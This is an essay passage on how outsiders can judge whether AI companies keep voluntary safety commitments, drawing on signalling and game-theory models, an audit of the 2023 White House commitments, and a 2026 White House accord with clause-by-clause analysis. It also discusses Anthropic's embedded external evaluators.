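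The Commission rejects Meta's main complaint, saying that the code creates no new obligations and doesn't exceed the scope of the Act. Meta's objection could still be sincere. The AI Office checks signatories against the specific measures in the code, and a lawyer might believe that a company could satisfy the Act's more general wording by doing less. But a company that simply wanted to do less would make the same objection.

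Meta's decision not to sign the safety chapter counts slightly against it. Companies could sign single chapters, as xAI did, so dislike of the copyright rules wouldn't explain that decision. But refusing to sign brought Meta more paperwork and possibly more scrutiny, and it still has to obey the law. A company that planned to cheat might have preferred to sign and keep quiet.

Meta has since signed a different EU code. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) announced in July that the company would join the code on labelling AI-generated content. This shows that Meta doesn't reject every voluntary EU code, but not much more, because Meta had already announced its own approach to labelling in early 2024, and more than 180 organisations had signed the code, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the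 microscope* (2026).

The signatures on the 2025 code have been a poor guide to conduct so far. Mistral signed the whole code but came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer index of safety practices, and Meta came fourth without signing any of it. The three companies with the best grades did all sign, but two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, then had the security incidents of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices in response.

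xAI's case is similar. In January 2026, according to Help Net Security, the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared there. The investigation concerned Grok, xAI's chatbot. An investigation isn't a verdict, and this one falls under a different law. But anyone who had taken xAI's signature on the safety chapter as a general assurance about its products would have been disappointed within six months.

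The code may also have suffered from Goodhart's law. While the experts were still drafting it, Tech Policy Press complained that some people in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success". American companies were lobbying for a weaker text at the time, and officials who measure success by signatures find it hard to ignore a company that threatens not to sign, so a long list of signatories could partly reflect how much the drafters had conceded.

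### The cost of believing nobody

Enough cases like these can lead outsiders to treat every safety statement as marketing. That protects them from being fooled, but it also leaves a sincere developer with no way to be believed.

The earlier signal costs a sincere developer 4, and an insincere one can't afford to send it. If outsiders refuse to trust it anyway, the sincere developer pays 4 and gets nothing, so it stops sending the signal. Cynics then see that no company makes sacrifices to prove its good intentions, and they take this as confirmation of their view. The developer may still be careful for its own reasons, but it no longer has a reason to spend money showing it.

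Rosenstock describes a model she built with Cailin O'Connor that points to the same problem. Players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and a player who has let the other down can apologise. Apologies can help cooperation survive if they require a sacrifice or are hard to fake, and if the same players meet often enough. But cooperation never starts unless some players are willing to accept an apology at the risk that the other player will exploit them.

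Complete cynicism is also impossible to refute. The cynic calls a company's alarming results about its own model hype and its reassuring ones a whitewash. Because his view fits anything a company might do, it can't help him tell a careful company from a careless one. A sceptic does better to say in advance what would change his mind, as thezvi did when he promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it paused for long enough at a high enough cost.

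Rosenstock adds that signals can mislead without anyone intending it. If people assume that every misleading signal is deliberate, asking a company what it meant sounds like an accusation. The company is likely to respond through its lawyers, and the person who asked may never find out that the cause was, for example, a badly written blog post.

### How confident an observer needs to be

Some mistakes are worse than others, so an observer has to consider the consequences of being wrong as well as the evidence. Suppose a regulator can either rely on a developer's promise to halt a dangerous project or impose a rule. If she wrongly trusts the developer, the project may go ahead, whereas if she wrongly distrusts it, a sincere company has to follow a rule it didn't need.

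Suppose trusting an insincere developer is nine times as bad as distrusting a sincere one, and the regulator faces ten developers, nine of whom are sincere. If she trusts all ten, she makes one mistake, which is as bad as the nine lesser mistakes she would make by distrusting them all. She should therefore rely on a promise only when she is more than 90% confident that the developer would keep it.

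If wrongly trusting a developer is k times as bad as wrongly distrusting one, the threshold for trust is a probability of k/(k + 1). The last column of the table shows how informative a signal must be to raise an observer's confidence from 40% to that threshold.

| How many times worse it is to trust wrongly | Confidence needed | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5 |
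| 3 | 75% | 4.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 13.5 |
| 99 | 99% | About 150 |

The demanding pledge had a likelihood ratio of 7, which is enough for the second row but not the third. A job applicant who could resign if the company let her down might reasonably rely on it. The regulator should not rely on it, even though she thinks the developer is probably sincere, and her caution gives a sincere developer no reason to be insulted.

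Two people can therefore agree on how likely a company is to keep its word and still disagree about whether to rely on it. Someone who thinks needless rules would delay new medicines may consider wrongly trusting the company about as bad as wrongly distrusting it. Someone who fears that AI could kill everyone may think wrongly trusting it is at least 1,000 times worse. This second person would need to be at least 99.9% sure that the company will keep its word, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,500. A public pledge is unlikely to be that informative, so whether the developer sounds sincere hardly matters to this person's decision.

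## Checking conduct instead of inferring intentions

The regulator who needs to be 90% sure of a developer before relying on its promise will rarely become that sure by judging its sincerity, but she can ask for a promise she can check. If a company promises that an outside firm will test its next model before release, she needs to know whether the firm ran the test, what it found, and whether the company released the model anyway. She doesn't need to know why the company agreed, because a test arranged only for fear of a fine protects the public as well as one arranged out of conscience.

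Brundage and colleagues made an early case for this approach in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They thought ethics principles gave outsiders too little to hold developers to, and wanted developers to make claims specific enough to test against evidence. A competitor could then find out whether a rival was cutting corners, and a regulator could trace the causes of an accident. Their suggestions for producing this evidence included outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, logs of what a system did, and precise measurement of the computing power a project used. Outside audits of AI developers barely existed at the time, and the paper recommended a task force to work out how to conduct and fund them.

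### What makes a promise testable

A promise is easiest to check if it names an act, a date and a responsible person, offers evidence that outsiders can inspect, and sets a consequence for failure. The table compares a vague promise about security with an invented one that has all five parts.

| Part | Vague promise | Testable promise |
|---|---|---|
| Act | We will protect our models | An outside firm will try to steal a copy of our best model |
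| Date | In due course | By 30 June |
| Responsible person | The company | The head of security, by name |
| Evidence | The company's assurance | The firm's own summary, published by 31 August |
| Consequence | Some criticism | The company forfeits a $50 million deposit |

If a pledge leaves out any of these parts, the company can more easily avoid keeping it. Anthropic promised to organise conversations in "the coming months", so it has no fixed deadline to miss. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of its computing power, but outsiders couldn't see how much the team received. If no specific person is responsible for a pledge, each manager can assume that another is handling it.

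Precise promises have drawbacks too. The company in the last column could hire a firm that is bad at stealing models and meet both deadlines, yet its models could still be easy to steal. A detailed promise also becomes outdated quickly, since a test that suits this year's models may be useless for next year's. That is a reason to publish what the firm tried and found, not only that the company passed, so that other experts can judge whether the test was any good.

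### Sixteen companies and the 2023 commitments

The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 left out most of the five parts. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to check them anyway. It covers 16 companies: seven that signed in July 2023, eight that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

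The eight commitments ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to supporting research on society's greatest challenges. None specified how much a company had to do. Wang and colleagues therefore took 30 phrases from the text and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and anything from after 31 December 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

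OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%). Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score ranges from 52% to 54% across versions of the paper. The published proceedings give 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. The 53.3% figure is consistent with the separate averages for each wave of signatories.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the scores it describes add up to 8 points out of a possible 48, which is 17%.)

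The answers to individual questions are more revealing than the totals.

| Question | Companies with a point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Does it report what its models can do? | 16 |
| Does it belong to a forum for sharing information? | 16 |
| Does it report what its models shouldn't be used for? | 15 |
| Does it share non-public information with the government? | 2 |
| Does it test for every risk that the commitments list? | 2 |
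| Does it empower its trust and safety teams? | 2 |
| Does it have a programme for detecting insider threats? | 1 |
| Does it support efforts to help citizens understand AI? | 0 |

Companies scored well on promises that suited their business or required little of them. For example, a developer already wants customers to know what its models can do. All 16 companies earned the point for participating in a forum by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models.

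These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company that guards its weights well but never mentions it scores zero, just like one that leaves them unprotected. It may have good reason to keep quiet, because describing its defences could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Still, at least one company got a point on each of the three questions about weights, so a developer can evidently disclose something about its security without revealing enough to help a thief.

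A high score can be misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those without models that generate sound or images got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

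The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, with an average of 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This is weaker evidence for membership than it looks, because the Forum admits only companies that publish guidelines on risk, and companies earn points for publishing. Membership was also the main reason some companies got a point for sharing information on risks. The scores come from a single date, so they can't show whether joining the Forum or signing the commitments changed what any company did.

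Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as success, suit each company's business, and require companies to report publicly, for example after six months. Suiting the business matters because several signatories mostly don't develop models, and a low score for protecting model weights reveals little about the character of a company that has few to protect.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

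A missing date caused a dispute in 2025. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Google and 15 other companies had promised to be publicly transparent about how they manage the risks of their most advanced models. They could withhold information that would increase risk or was too commercially sensitive to justify publishing. They also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments help assess the risks.

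Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without its usual safety report. It published a short report on 16 April and a fuller one later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

In the spring, Google said that it considered the release experimental and would publish the report when the model became generally available. It also said it had already tested the model's safety. In August, it told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. TIME reported that Google gave the institute access only after the public release.

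The parliamentarians had a good case that Google hadn't served the purpose of its promise. A safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and the public could use this one for three weeks before Google published anything. Calling the release experimental didn't reduce the risk to them. But the Seoul text set no deadline for the report and didn't require companies to give a government institute access before release, so on a literal reading Google probably kept its promise, though late.

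The two sides hardly disagreed about the dates, so better evidence about Google's conduct wouldn't have settled the dispute. Google could have avoided it by promising to publish its safety report no later than the day anyone outside the company could use the model. Anyone could then have compared the two dates to check whether Google had kept its promise.

### The White House accord, clause by clause

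On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The original text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, had four clauses and no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates.

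| Clause | What each company promised | Date set in December | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them hacking | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Firm for both, but no date yet for the controls themselves |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 | Firm |
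| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Firm for hiring, but no date for the first audit |
| Board committee | To oversee the teams and auditors and make sure the company fixes problems | A meeting by 31 January 2027 | Only an aim |

In the White House statement, which CNA quotes, the companies made firmer commitments on some measures than on others. They "agreed" to form the team and hire the auditor, and "committed" to having minimum standards. But each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, so a company whose committee first meets in March can truthfully claim to have aimed for January. The Chinese technology site IT之家 missed this distinction in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), reporting that the companies had promised to set up the committee by 31 January.

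Hiring an auditor is the easiest promise to check, if the company names the auditor. It is also easy to keep without achieving much, because a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if no one had yet examined a model. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the text doesn't specify what an auditor must test. A company would satisfy the third clause whether its auditor spent a week reading policies or six months testing safeguards.

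The minimum standards have a similar weakness. A company that writes its own standards can choose ones it already meets, as chemical companies could when they assessed their own progress under Responsible Care. The clause on internal controls is also incomplete. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes more of the White House statement, says the roadmap will cover "critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity". IT之家 noted that nobody had yet fully defined those areas.

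The accord does more to assign responsibility than to give the public evidence. Six named executives signed it, and the board committee would make each company's directors partly responsible. But under the four clauses, the auditors' reports go to the committee, not to the public. An outsider may therefore learn that Meta has hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, and National Law Review notes that it puts no federal agency in charge of supervising compliance. Trump called it "morally binding", and Infosecurity Magazine reported his view that AI firms should police themselves. The task force might embarrass a company that missed a deadline. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*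 (2026). The report would be due about 1 February 2027, the day after the last deadline, but it doesn't have to cover compliance.

A company that lied might also face a penalty under older laws. In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of deceiving users by breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The commission could in principle bring a similar case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. It would have more trouble challenging a stated aim. Another obstacle is that the president, who chooses the commission's leaders, thinks AI firms should police themselves.

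As of early December 2026, none of the deadlines had passed. Whether a company meets them will reveal more in some cases than in others. Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports over the year to October, so hiring an outside evaluator by 31 December would reveal nothing new about it. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so a clause about monitoring models affects less of its business than of OpenAI's.

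### What a penalty adds

Han and colleagues examined voluntary promises in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). In their model, teams race to build a powerful technology, and each can take safety precautions or skip them. A team that skips them moves faster but risks a disaster in which it would lose everything it would have won.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, two teams compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 50. A team that cuts corners works 1.5 times as fast, so it earns 1.5 times as much in the same period, but it has a 50% chance of disaster. Against a careful team it always finishes first, so its expected payoff is 100 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 75. If both cut corners, each has an expected payoff of half that, or 37.5.

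| What a team earns | The other team is careful | The other team cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 0 |
| It cuts corners | 75 | 37.5 |

These numbers make the race a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful doesn't help by itself, because a team that breaks it still earns 75 instead of 50.

Suppose that a team loses 30 if it makes the promise and breaks it. Cutting corners against a careful team is then worth only 45, so a team that expects the other to keep its promise will keep its own. But a team that expects the other to cheat will still cheat, because cheating earns it 7.5 and keeping the promise earns it nothing. If the penalty is above 37.5, keeping the promise is the best choice whatever the other team does.

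The penalty works only if someone detects the breach. If auditors catch half of all breaches, a penalty of 40 means an average loss of 20 for a team that cheats, which is less than the 25 it gains by cheating against a careful team. The penalty would have to be above 75 to make honesty the best choice in every case. Better audits allow a smaller penalty, but with no penalty, a team that cheats against a careful one still gains 25 even if the audit is perfect.

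A government could instead punish every team that cuts corners, whether or not it has promised anything. Han and colleagues warn that this can do harm when the danger is small. If the chance of disaster is 10% rather than 50%, two teams that cut corners earn 67.5 each, compared with 50 if both are careful, so a blanket rule would slow useful work for little benefit. They prefer to let teams choose whether to join a binding agreement, and to penalise only those that join and then break it. They found that this produced good outcomes across the situations they modelled, whether the other teams or an institution imposed the penalty.

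The case against blanket rules depends on the model's assumption that the team that causes a disaster loses its winnings and nobody else is hurt. A disaster with advanced AI could harm millions of people who had no part in the race, which would justify caution at a much lower level of risk. A voluntary agreement also does not bind a company that declines to join, and that company may be the most dangerous one.

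Signing an agreement would also reveal more about a company's intentions if breaking it carried a penalty. The White House accord has no penalty, so its six signatures reveal little about which companies will keep it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a more demanding check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He committed Anthropic to this step whether or not others followed.

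Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. As reported there, he did not name an evaluator, give a starting date or set terms for publishing the results.

Anthropic acted on its promise within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that other evaluators get less access.

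| Level | What evaluators can examine | Who decides whether they publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (includes SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit) | Narrow questions | Anthropic |
| Middle | More of the company's information | The evaluator |
| Highest (only METR so far) | Nearly what an employee can see | The evaluator, though Anthropic can remove some details |

The right to publish matters most here, because it prevents Anthropic from releasing only the flattering results. Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team works separately from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and that Anthropic wants its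 evaluators to own no shares in the company and be financially independent of it.

This arrangement has most of the parts of a testable promise. Anthropic has named the act and the evaluator, the work has started, and outsiders can expect published findings. But the arrangement sets no penalty for breaking the promise. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their report, but no law stops Anthropic from ending METR's access. Anthropic would have to do so publicly, though, and many people would draw their own conclusions about why.

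The access is also some evidence about Anthropic's intentions. Letting in six inquisitive outsiders who can publish what they find is riskier for a company with bad practices to hide, and Spence's theory requires a signal to be harder for insincere companies to send. But investors might also find the arrangement reassuring, which gives an insincere company with few secrets a reason to copy it.

OpenAI had not yet carried out its promise in mid-October, when UA.News covered Anthropic's announcement. The accord gives OpenAI until 31 December to hire an external auditor, but an auditor with far less access than METR's team would satisfy it. A fair test of Altman's promise would therefore be whether OpenAI has evaluators working inside the company with the right to publish, rather than whether it meets the accord's deadline.

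In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) now calls for a law on advanced AI that covers embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. A legal duty would add the missing penalty and would also apply to companies that never volunteered. He also wrote that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. This overstates the similarity, because the accord asks for an outside assessment but not for access like an employee's.

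Evaluators have to check a company's conduct against some standard, and that standard may be too low. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that even the level of safety Anthropic wants its rivals to match is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, METR could find that Anthropic follows all of its own practices, and the public would still be in danger. METR can reduce this problem by publishing its own view of the risks along with its findings on compliance.

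### What an audit can't observe

An evaluator can observe what a company has done and is doing, but not what it would do in a situation that hasn't arisen, which is what outsiders most want to know about a promise to halt a dangerous project.

Amodei writes in his November essay that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". No evaluator can test this promise while he still believes AI can be built safely. Even if the evidence began to suggest otherwise, the company could avoid stopping by being slow to change its mind, and an outsider would have trouble telling that from honest disagreement about the evidence.

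A good record is only limited evidence that a company will keep its future commitments. Suppose an evaluator checks 20 of a company's commitments and finds that it kept them all. If the commitments were independent and equally hard to keep, the company's failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a company with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 20 checks. This estimate applies only to commitments similar to those checked. If the most expensive of them cost $5 million, they are a poor guide to what the company would do when keeping a commitment cost $5 billion.

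The evaluator can still examine the company's preparations for stopping or delaying its work. She can find out who has the authority to stop a training run, whether that person's pay depends on the release date, and whether the company could afford a delay of six months. She can read the minutes of meetings where someone proposed a delay and see who won the argument. If the company has set a threshold for stopping, she can check whether its staff measure the danger honestly or change the test when a model gets close to the threshold.

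She could also ask for a drill, in which staff bring the board a fictional but alarming test result and the directors decide what to do. This might reveal that nobody knows who is in charge, or that the computers take three days to shut down safely. It wouldn't reveal much about the directors' resolve, because they would know that no customer was waiting for the model and no competitor was about to overtake the company.

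The answers also go out of date when a company's leaders or circumstances change. Evaluators who stay inside the company can notice such changes sooner than auditors who visit once a year. If a model turned out to be dangerous, these evaluators could report within days whether the company had stopped as promised. Until then, anyone relying on the promise would not know whether the company would keep it.
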